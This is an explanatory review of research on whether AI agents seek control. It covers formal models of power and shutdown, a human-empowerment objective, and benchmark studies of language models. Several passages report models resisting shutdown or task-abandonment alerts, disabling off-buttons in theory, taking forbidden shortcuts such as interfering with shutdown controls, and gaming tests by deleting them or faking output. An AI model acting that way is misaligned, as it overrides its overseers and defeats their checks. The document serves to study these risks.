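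Thorstad finds the first half of this unsurprising, since he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from human designers, who could easily make the weight on the human region large. Resources would then flow towards people, which is "not obviously a bad thing". That seems right if the agent's idea of a good state is close to what people want, but a large weight on the wrong idea produces the outcome in the last row of the table.

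### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption may be that the agent acts in every region at every step, so work in one place never delays work in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on it when they argue that richer resources in space wouldn't protect the Earth, because the agent could take both. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds another 100 million joules in plants and other biomass. But an agent with a limited number of machines has to choose where to send them, and it might leave the poorer or better-defended places alone for a long time.

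The model also assumes that spare resources never do any harm. The agent can leave them unused, and they don't need guarding and don't attract rivals. Resistance matters only because it affects which cheap lunches exist. If people in a region would fight back and destroy more than the agent could take, there is no cheap lunch there.

The agent must also have a use for more resources. If the second region already read 1111, an agent that cared only about that region would have no reason to burn anything. Finally, the agent finds the best plan in a world that splits into independent regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents can't find the best plan and that real physics has no such boundaries. They expect that a system that only approximates the best plan would also strip a region if it could work out how.

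### Control through a few summary variables

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the world contains resources. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an explanation of why it does. Responding to Turner's work on POWER, he objected that a Markov decision process treats the world as an undivided state. This makes it hard to say which parts of the world an agent controls, or what two agents are competing for.

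Wentworth begins by observing that most details don't matter at a distance. One star's pull on another depends on its mass and position, and hardly at all on how the gas inside it is moving. The same is true of distance in time. In a strategy game such as StarCraft, a player can move units and replace buildings, so their exact positions now have little effect on what the player can do much later, while the amount of resources the player has makes a large difference.

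Nearby events affect distant ones only through a few summary variables. Two agents with distant goals both need to control those variables, even if their goals are completely different. This would explain why both might want the same money or energy.

Wentworth compares the underlying physics to a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Information gets lost over many steps unless each step preserves it almost perfectly. In a sealed box of gas, the paths of individual molecules soon become impossible to predict, but the total energy and number of molecules stay the same. A bank balance similarly keeps its value until someone spends it, whereas a well-placed chair is useful only until somebody moves it.

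Turner welcomed the proposal but thought part of it was too strong. Wentworth had written that an agent whose goals don't involve the nearby details cares only about controlling the summary. Turner added "if it cares at all". An agent that values every outcome equally doesn't care about the summary either, and he expected the same to be true of agents with some less trivial goals. In the key example, the ending depends on whether the agent has the key, but not on which hand it used to pick it up. An agent that likes all four endings equally doesn't care about either.

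The proposal also doesn't cover agents whose goals are close at hand, such as the one fetching milk. Wentworth expected his account to agree with POWER, but he didn't prove it.

### The price of the key

The key example lets us put numbers on these costs. Suppose that the worth of each ending is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The best ending in the room is then worth 3/4 on average, and O is worth 1/2. If an agent had to decide about the key before it knew its own goal, it would accept any one of the following:

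- A cost of up to 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25.
- A risk of up to one third of ending up with nothing, because 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.
- A delay of five steps, compared with going off, if γ⁵ × 3/4 is more than 1/2. This requires γ to be above about 0.92.

The last figure assumes that the agent gets no reward while it waits. How long a delay it would accept depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Longest delay worth accepting |
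|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.9 | 3 steps |
| 0.95 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 40 steps |
| 0.999 | 405 steps |

Real agents know their goals, so some will accept a much higher cost than this and others will accept none. About 65 per cent of these agents take the key at a cost of 0.1, almost exactly half at 0.25, and about 27 per cent at 0.5.

For an agent with a particular goal, let b be the value of the best ending in the room and o the value of O. The agent will give up as much as b − o in value and accept a risk of up to 1 − o/b. A five-step delay is worthwhile if γ⁵ is greater than o/b.

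| The agent's goal | Highest cost | Highest risk of losing everything | γ needed for a five-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is worth 1, everything else 0 | 1 | Anything short of certainty | Anything above 0 |
| Y is worth 1, O is worth 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.979 |
| Y is worth 0.06, O is worth 0.02 | 0.04 | 67% | 0.803 |
| O is worth 1, everything else 0 | 0 | None | No value is high enough |

The third agent would give up almost nothing for the key, but it would accept a two-in-three risk of losing everything to get it, since it has very little to lose. So an agent that refuses to give something up for control may still gamble for it.

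### Reasons to decline

The second agent in the table is already close to meeting its goal. It can gain only 0.1 from the key, so a modest loss or risk is enough to deter it. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of success can add at most one percentage point, so it would be foolish to accept a 2 per cent risk of ruin for that gain.

A short horizon has a similar effect. If an agent's task ends after four steps, a lever that only becomes usable at the fifth is worthless to it. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem in their results on shutdown by considering agents that maximize their long-run average reward. But a short horizon only rules out slow forms of control. Copying a password takes a second and may help with a ten-minute task.

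Control also takes energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proposes reporting the most empowerment an agent can have within a given energy budget. Suppose that fetching the key takes 1 joule and going off takes none. An agent with an average budget of a quarter of a joule can fetch the key a quarter of the time, which gives it 1.21 bits of empowerment. A second quarter of a joule adds 0.58 bits, and a third adds 0.21, which brings the agent to the maximum of 2 bits.

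The paper also suggests a rough physical yardstick for the cost of control, based on Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Lifting a ten-gram key by one metre takes about 0.1 joules, some 20 billion billion times the yardstick's figure for choosing among three endings. The laws of physics therefore allow control that uses far less energy, and the cost of real motors and computers is what deters an agent today.

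Some levers also close off other options, as the key does with O. A coin that the agent could later exchange for any of the four endings would be worth up to 0.3, compared with 0.25 for the key, because the best of four endings is worth 0.8 on average. The difference is small because it is averaged over all goals, and only the quarter of agents that like O best gain from having the coin instead of the key. Those agents gain 0.2 on average. This is one reason to expect agents to prefer money to specialised equipment when they don't yet know what they will need.

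### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that these reservations matter much less to an agent with a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better than that for any agent that maximises expected utility. Absolute power is probably impossible, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goal. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, and an agent without power gets one of them at random. A hard-to-please agent, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, has an expected value of only 0.001, so it would accept up to a 99.9 per cent risk of losing everything for the chance to choose the outcome. An easy-to-please agent, with 999 outcomes worth 1, would accept at most a 0.1 per cent risk. Both want absolute power, but only the first is likely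 to fight for it. Tarsney makes a similar exception for agents that already have very good prospects or would face very high costs.

Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where many agents hold one another in check. Even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, and those who pursue it take great risks and give up things they might want, such as a quiet private life. Suppose that seeking power would carry a 10 per cent risk of ruin but, if the agent avoided ruin, would raise its chance of reaching its goal from 50 to 55 per cent. Its overall chance would then be 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5 per cent, so it would do slightly better not to seek power. He concludes that in a world like this, knowing that power is useful for most goals may not help much in predicting what AI systems will do.

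Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar view about trade. Their agent trades with people as long as it gains more from trade than from force. They think this is reasonable to expect only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

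## When one agent's control reduces another's

An agent can gain control without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends who order a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them asked for other toppings, the rest would defer. Each friend could bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

This is possible because we work out each friend's power while holding the others' behaviour fixed. Two friends couldn't both use their power at once to get different pizzas. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can be sure of an outcome only if nobody else can prevent it. He leaves the exact conditions for others to work out. So even if AI systems would seek power, we would need a further argument to show that people would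 lose it.

### Two agents and one key

Suppose Ada and Ben both stand outside the room in the key example, there is only one key, and they share the same ending. If Ada takes the key, she chooses X, Y or Z for both of them. If nobody takes it, they both get O. Each ending's value to each person is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and delay doesn't matter.

Ada can expect 0.75 with the key. What Ben can expect depends on how his goals relate to hers. If their goals are identical, he can also expect 0.75. If their goals are unrelated, her choice is no better for him than a random one, so he can expect 0.5. If their goals are exactly opposed, so that an ending worth 0.9 to her is worth 0.1 to him, he can expect 0.25.

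Now suppose Ben can cancel Ada's choice after she makes it. If he does, they both get O. The table shows what each can expect on average.

| Goals | Ada, no veto | Ben, no veto | Ada, Ben has a veto | Ben, with his veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Exactly opposed | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If their goals are identical, the veto helps them both, because Ben uses it only when O is better for both. If their goals are opposed, Ada loses 0.3 from it. She would then give up more to remove the veto than she would have given up for the key, which was worth 0.25 to her. An off-switch is a veto of this kind.

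Whether Ada has reduced Ben's power also depends on what his situation is compared with. If their goals are unrelated and there is no veto, Ben is 0.25 worse off than if he had taken the key himself, but no worse off than if nobody had taken it.

If Ben had a separate room with levers that didn't affect Ada, each of them would have 0.75 whatever the other wanted. Giving him a copy of Ada's key wouldn't have the same effect, because there would still be only one ending and whoever pulled a lever first would settle it. Control is therefore rivalrous when agents want different values for the same variable and at least one of them can settle it or block the other.

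### POWER with two agents

POWER assumes that an agent acts optimally, but with two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. There may be several Nash equilibria, and each could give a different figure. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoid this problem by having a "human" agent learn first and an "AI" agent learn second:

1. They draw a reward function for the human and train it while the AI moves at random.
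2. They freeze the human's policy, draw a reward function for the AI, and train the AI to do as well as it can against that policy.
3. They calculate how much reward each agent can expect from each state when both follow these policies, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

The formula for POWER stays the same, except that the human's value in each state is now the value of following its frozen policy while the AI also acts. This order of learning represents an AI that learns so fast that people's behavior seems fixed by comparison.

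Harris and Suo placed the two agents in a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 states, one for each combination of positions. The agents' rewards were independent, so their goals were unrelated. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the states. A negative correlation means that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

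| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every case, but for different reasons. When agents with short horizons could share a cell, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 if the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 if the AI was at a junction. The AI had more POWER at junctions, and the human's position had little effect on the AI's POWER. The AI's gain therefore came from its own freedom of movement, and the human's loss was a side effect.

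When the agents couldn't share a cell, either could block the other's path. With short horizons, both agents had less POWER when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, which weakened the conflict. With long horizons, the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, so it benefited directly from restricting the human. Harris and Suo were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared once γ rose above about 0.9.

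Harris and Suo had earlier tried a grid of nine cells. When the two agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris and Suo then gave the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until that probability reached about 0.2.

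These experiments come from *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a series on whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with them by default. The series also introduces POWERplay, an open-source set of tools for running similar experiments. It doesn't establish how common such conflicts are. Harris and Suo describe only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran, and they call their evidence anecdotal.

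The results also depend on how the rewards are defined. Each reward is assigned to a combination of positions, so each agent's reward depends partly on where the other agent is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the agents could pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation would be zero. So "unrelated goals" here means independent preferences about the same variables. That may describe people and an AI system with large-scale goals for the planet they share, but it fits a system with a narrow task less well.

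### Empowerment in groups

Shah and colleagues extend empowerment to several agents by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. In the simplest case, with one quantity to control, an agent's empowerment in bits is

½ log₂(1 + signal / (background noise + interference))

If the signal has a strength of 3 and the background noise a strength of 1, the agent has 1 bit of control. If another agent adds interference with a strength of 2, the first agent's control falls to half a bit. Since the formula leaves out goals, other agents' actions count as interference even if everyone wants the same thing.

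In one experiment, two agents each controlled the hinge of a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joined the pendulums' tips. Each agent acted to maximise its own empowerment over the angle of its pendulum. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker agent. When they were about equally strong, both could get their pendulums upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated the other. The stronger agent dominated because it could impose its movements on the weaker one through the tendon, though neither agent had a goal of dominating.

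Shah and colleagues then had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The assisted agent could now get upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone.

Another simulation used the flock of 125 agents that split into two opposing bands. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, they tended to align with their neighbours, and their average empowerment fell as they all came to move in the same direction. When each maximised its own empowerment, the average stayed much higher. In a version with 100 agents, all but one maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock, which gave up its freedom of direction. Helping one agent gain control can therefore reduce the control of many others, even if nobody competes for it.

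### What it means for people to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. This definition starts from what people want to be able to do, whereas "loss of control" to AI often means that people can no longer restrain an AI system.

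On their account, control has four requirements, and people can lose it when any of them fails:

| Requirement | How AI can undermine it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | Recommender systems radicalise users, who swap productive goals for unproductive ones |
| Sensing, deciding and acting | People who rely on AI to make decisions get worse at making them |
| Enough capacity to cope with disturbances | Fake AI-generated submissions swamp research journals |
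| Parts that pursue compatible goals | An Air Canada chatbot gave discounts that company policy didn't allow |

People can lose control without an AI system gaining it, as when a journal can't keep up with fake submissions and has less control over what it publishes. People can also stay in control of what matters to them without controlling every part of the process. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company lets its drivers decide how to drive but can still get its parcels delivered on time. Whether someone is in control depends on whose goals are considered and at what level.

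A weakness of this definition is that the people who set the goals also decide what counts as attainable, so they could gradually lower their ambitions and still seem to be in control throughout. Chin and colleagues partly allow for this by counting it as a loss of control when people can no longer set goals in some area of life. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power would show the decline more directly, because it uses a fixed list of goals.

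### Losing control in small steps

Chin and colleagues also summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose control of their civilisation. Economies, cultures and states respond to people's preferences partly because of the incentives that shape these institutions. As AI disrupts the institutions bit by bit, the incentives could lead each one away from what people want, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

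This could happen without anyone seeking power. In a made-up example, a town council makes ten unconnected yes-or-no decisions each year, so it has 10 bits of individual power. It hands the decisions over to software one at a time, because the software is cheaper and usually decides well. At first the council loses no power, since it can overrule the software whenever it likes.

The council then lays off the staff who understood these decisions, and its attempts to overrule the software start to fail. Suppose the software always chooses "yes", and the council can get "no" only 70 per cent of the time. The formula for individual power with ζ = 2 now gives log₂(1 + 0.7²) = 0.58 bits for each decision, or 5.75 bits for all ten. If the council eventually can't overrule the software at all, its power falls to 0 bits, even though each step saved money and the software never tried to gain anything.

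In Carlsmith's version of the argument about catastrophe, people lose power because AI systems seek it. The council loses its power without any AI system seeking power, so measuring whether AI systems seek control would miss this kind of loss. Measuring what people can still bring about would detect it.

### An AI system that maximises human power

Heitzig and Potham propose giving an AI system the goal of increasing people's power. The system doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It uses a model of how people would pursue each of many possible goals, and works out how its own actions would affect their chances. To combine different people's power at one moment, the proposal uses

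P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is one person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ sets how much the system dislikes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, P stays below 0 however much power the other gains. The system therefore has a strong reason to protect a person's last remaining choice.

The full objective then combines P over time and over possible futures:

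L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηP(u)))^ρ]

Here P(u) is the combined power u steps from now, and E is the average over possible futures. Both η and ρ are positive. Raising η makes the system avoid uneven power over time more strongly, and raising ρ makes it avoid uncertainty more strongly. The system maximises L "softly", meaning it is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. An action that would give one more bit is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, or 32 times if β = 5. Heitzig and Potham chose this because the formula will probably miss some aspects of power, and a system that maximised it fully could seriously damage those aspects.

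The list of goals can still change what the system prefers. In the Ada and Ben example, let their goals be unrelated, with no veto, ξ = 1 and ζ = 2. If only the four endings count as goals, P is −1.74 when Ada has the key and −1 when both are left with O, so the system prefers that nobody has the key. P is lower when Ada has it because what happens to Ben then depends on a choice he can't predict. If being in the room also counts as a goal, P is 0 when Ada has the key and still −1 with O, so the system prefers that she has it.

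### What the system does

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of this objective in a small grid world. A locked door stood between a person and part of the grid, and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without information about a person's goal. But the test had only one person and one door, so it doesn't show how the robot would divide power between people.

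Heitzig and Potham also derived mathematically how their system would behave in other situations. A system that maximised a person's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible, but theirs would offer about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably she picks the option she wants. With b = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six options.

The system also checks orders that may be mistakes. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and γ = 0.99, it asks her to confirm once before it acts. This raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. A second check would lower that chance slightly, because it adds delay and another chance to make a mistake. The system would also commit in advance to responding to orders in certain ways, since people can plan better if they know what it will do.

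Some of the other incentives are less welcome. In a model with one person, the system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed, it could never help her again. It leaves its pause button working unless it expects her to use the buttons too often or thinks she relies on it too much. A system that overestimates how helpful it is would therefore have more reason to disable the buttons that let people correct it.

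Heitzig and Potham also expect that the system might mislead people about how others will behave if this helps them coordinate, and that it might take power from some people to give it to others. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people. For example, it could do research and share all its findings, some of which only it could understand and use. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power also grows.

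The formula for L leaves out the AI's own power and so doesn't limit that power. It also calculates what people can achieve given what the AI will actually do. People could therefore score highly because a very powerful system always defers to them, as the friends do over the pizza, and lose almost everything if it stopped. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even try to minimise human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

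## Do trained AI systems seek control?

The theorems about what most goals favour describe agents that always find the best policy. Developers produce real AI systems by training, which repeatedly adjusts a system according to how well it performs. A trained system can fall far short of the best policy, and it may pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. Theorists have since dropped the assumption that agents always find the best policy, and researchers have begun to test language models that can operate a computer.

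### Retargetable decision-making

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider any process that takes a parameter and picks an outcome. The parameter could be a reward function or a setting on a dial. The process is retargetable if changing the parameter redirects it from one kind of outcome to another.

More exactly, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B in n ways if there are n swaps, each of which turns any parameter that favours A into an allowed parameter that favours B. Different swaps must also never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points. It follows that

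number of parameters that favour B ≥ n × number of parameters that favour A

The inequality holds within each family of parameters that swaps can turn into one another, because every parameter that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man. A ghost kills him if he goes left, but if he goes right he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Death is worth 10 in two of them, and a fruit is worth 10 in four. When death is worth 10, swapping its value with that of either fruit moves the 10 to that fruit, so n is 2, and 4 ≥ 2 × 2.

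The proof does not require the agent to pick the best outcome. In the key example, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to O, X, Y and Z. For each of five methods of choosing an ending, the table shows how many of these assignments make the agent more likely to take the key than to go off, and how many make it less likely.

| How the agent chooses | Key more likely | Going off more likely |
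|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best ending | 18 | 6 |
| Picks the best 70% of the time, each other ending 10% | 18 | 6 |
| Always picks the worst ending | 18 | 6 |
| Picks at random | 24 | 0 |
| Always goes off | 0 | 24 |

Even an agent that aims for the worst ending usually takes the key. The exception is the agent that always goes off, because it does so however the values are arranged.

The theorem also covers training, if we treat the reward function as the parameter and the trained agent's behaviour as the outcome. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to produce an agent that leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards for items can send the agent to other rooms. A better algorithm might explore far enough to find a sword. If it produces an agent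 that stays in the first room, which contains a key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword, and swapping the two rewards will produce an agent that leaves.

They therefore expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power over people. If they are right, a lack of power-seeking in weak systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. But this theorem, like those for optimal agents, counts parameters and does not account for which ones developers will choose.

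### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take the developers' choice into account. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" require the same moves and are both in the set. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent one of the goals in the set at random.

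The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Swapping the rewards of those states therefore doesn't change what the agent should have done in training, so the resulting goal is still in the set.

The argument compares shutdown with any state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other state's reward many times. If the agent cares enough about the future, the other state's discounted visit count is more than 1. So if shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than the other state's. Swapping the two rewards puts the higher one on the state that the agent can revisit, and shutdown is no longer optimal. With n such states, these swaps turn each goal that favours shutdown into n different goals that don't, so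 at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Suppose an agent meets the key example for the first time after training elsewhere, and going off shuts it down. It can stay in X, Y or Z, so n is 3 and taking the key is better for at least three-quarters of the goals. Let γ be 0.9 and the rewards be 10 for O, 1 for X and 0 for everything else. If the agent receives O's reward only once, going off is worth 9 and the plan for X is worth 8.1. Swapping the rewards of O and X changes these values to 0.9 and 81.

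This result is strong largely because shutdown gives a reward only once. If every reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, only about one goal in 15,000 favours shutdown, compared with 27.5 per cent when the off state, O, gives a reward at every step. An agent that wants to be off presumably wants to stay off, so the second model seems more natural for it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. She has never been in this situation before, so on Krakovna and Kramar's model her past does not constrain whether she steals it. But she has learned what theft is, so she will probably leave the snake alone. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown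 requests in many familiar settings is likely to honour one in an unfamiliar setting.

This is a strong objection to the figure of n/(n + 1), which depends on training having no influence on unfamiliar states. It does not show how well a particular system generalises. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all among the simplifying assumptions that need further work.

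Turner himself has doubts about the last assumption. A footnote in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* summarises his argument that training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. Reward determines how the training algorithm changes the agent, and those changes affect how the agent behaves in other situations. A delivery robot rewarded for handing over parcels might learn habits such as going to doors and holding out its arm, without pursuing reward or even deliveries. *The Veto Variable* applies the same caution to both theorems, and points out that Krakovna and Kramar replace the assumption of optimality with a different idealisation.

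### Switching off on request

Krakovna and Kramar's agent decides whether to avoid shutdown without anyone asking it to switch off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a related result about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off-button. Under six assumptions, such an agent will try to prevent the button from working if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on. Thorstad replies that in a dangerous case people would first ask the agent to stop, and the request would give it a reason to think carrying on is dangerous.

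Suppose an agent in the key example values Y at 1 and O at 0. Somebody asks it to shut down, and it concludes that the lever for Y has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −100. Taking the key is now worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so the agent shuts down. This reasoning works only if the agent cares about the disaster and trusts the warning. Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to lack such concern needs to argue for that claim, since failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

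Developers can also try to train agents not to care how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds where agents collected coins and could extend the game by pressing a button. The agents learned to choose each possible game length about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a two-step game can become a five-step game with far more coins, such an agent still chooses the longer game only half the time.

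### Unneeded control on a Linux computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave language models the job of administering a computer running the Linux operating system in a sandbox, isolated from real systems. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks, such as creating a user account that could read logs but not change them, and wrote down its thoughts alongside each command. Every task was possible without extra control, but extra control would have offered some advantage.

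Another language model then read the records and looked for five kinds of behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, or arranging to keep running |
| Increasing autonomy | Taking privileges that the task doesn't require |
| Resource acquisition | Hoarding resources or collecting unnecessary data |
| Environment modification | Making unauthorised changes, or stretching the task to justify them |
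| Strategic concealment | Hiding commands or tampering with logs |

Seven models did each of the ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 runs. The judge flagged 51 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all runs. The next table gives the corrected rate for each model, with average scores from 0 to 1 for two other failures. Specification gaming means passing a test without doing the work it checks for. Goal-modification resistance means refusing an instruction to abandon the task.

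| Model | Power-seeking | Specification gaming | Goal-modification resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for more than half of the confirmed cases. It often finished its task and immediately started another from the list, inventing the instructions it hadn't received yet. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, so even the highest rate may overstate how much the model sought control.

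The rates could also be too low if the judge missed cases. The human reviewers checked a random sample of 51 tasks that the judge had passed, and then some more, and found no missed cases. Azarm and colleagues assumed that there were none in the other passed tasks. But finding none in a sample of 51 is compatible with missed cases in almost 6 per cent of passed tasks, which would make the overall rate several times higher.

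To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and carry on despite signals to stop. The judge, which was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it could recognise blatant cases, but is weaker evidence that it could recognise subtle ones.

Threatening the models didn't generally make them seek power. In one condition, models were told they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. The judge flagged power-seeking in 1 per cent of tasks in that condition and 2 per cent when there was no threat. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to fix earlier tasks when its score was too low, but it said openly what it was doing. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks. The judge flagged it in 8.7 per cent of tasks that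 took 16 to 20 turns and 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer.

Specification gaming was more common than power-seeking in most of the models. GPT-5.2 deleted a test after struggling to pass it, and GPT-5 mini built a fake program that produced the output a test expected. Grok 4 Fast behaved best partly because it gave up early. It completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed up to 75 per cent.

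The most striking failures came when the researchers sent a model an alert telling it to abandon its task. The alert included a security code from the model's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts as tricks because they arrived as ordinary user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and demanded better proof.

Azarm and colleagues left these refusals out of the power-seeking rates, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Including them would make the rates much higher for three models. But a careful human administrator might also doubt a sudden order to drop everything, so a refusal doesn't show that a model was trying to keep control.

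The benchmark counts actions of kinds that usually give an agent more control than its task needs. It doesn't measure how much an action adds to a model's reachable states, empowerment or POWER. An agent that only wants to finish a short task has little use for extra control, so the theory of instrumental goals would predict low rates of these actions in this setting. Low rates are therefore weak evidence against the theory.

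### Forbidden shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested situations in which extra control could help a model do its job. They designed seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running on a tight budget | Take another team's credits without approval |
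| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Use an account assigned to someone else |
| Roll out software during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost cut-off | Interfere with the cost or shutdown controls |
| Submit an analysis before a machine closes down | Interfere with the shutdown, or forge the submission |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

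Some of these shortcuts, such as interfering with a shutdown, are standard examples of convergent instrumental goals. Others are ordinary rule-breaking that the researchers included for comparison.

Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 168 samples per model. A program checked the final state of the computer to see whether the model had used the shortcut, so the main results didn't depend on another model's grading. After two manual corrections, models had used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1 per cent.

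Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent, and none exceeded 6.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it, although zero out of 168 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

The conditions greatly affected the rates. Each rate in this table comes from 210 samples, and the rate for models under observation follows from the reported totals.

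| Condition | Shortcut used |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but someone is watching | 2.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and the framing is existential | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

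The most informative comparison for a causal account is between the two conditions that permit the shortcut. This is like welding the levers in the key example to see whether the agent still takes the key. The models used the shortcut far more often when it helped, which suggests that usefulness was part of the reason for many of these actions. That is closer to the idea of an instrumental goal than a simple count of suspicious behaviour.

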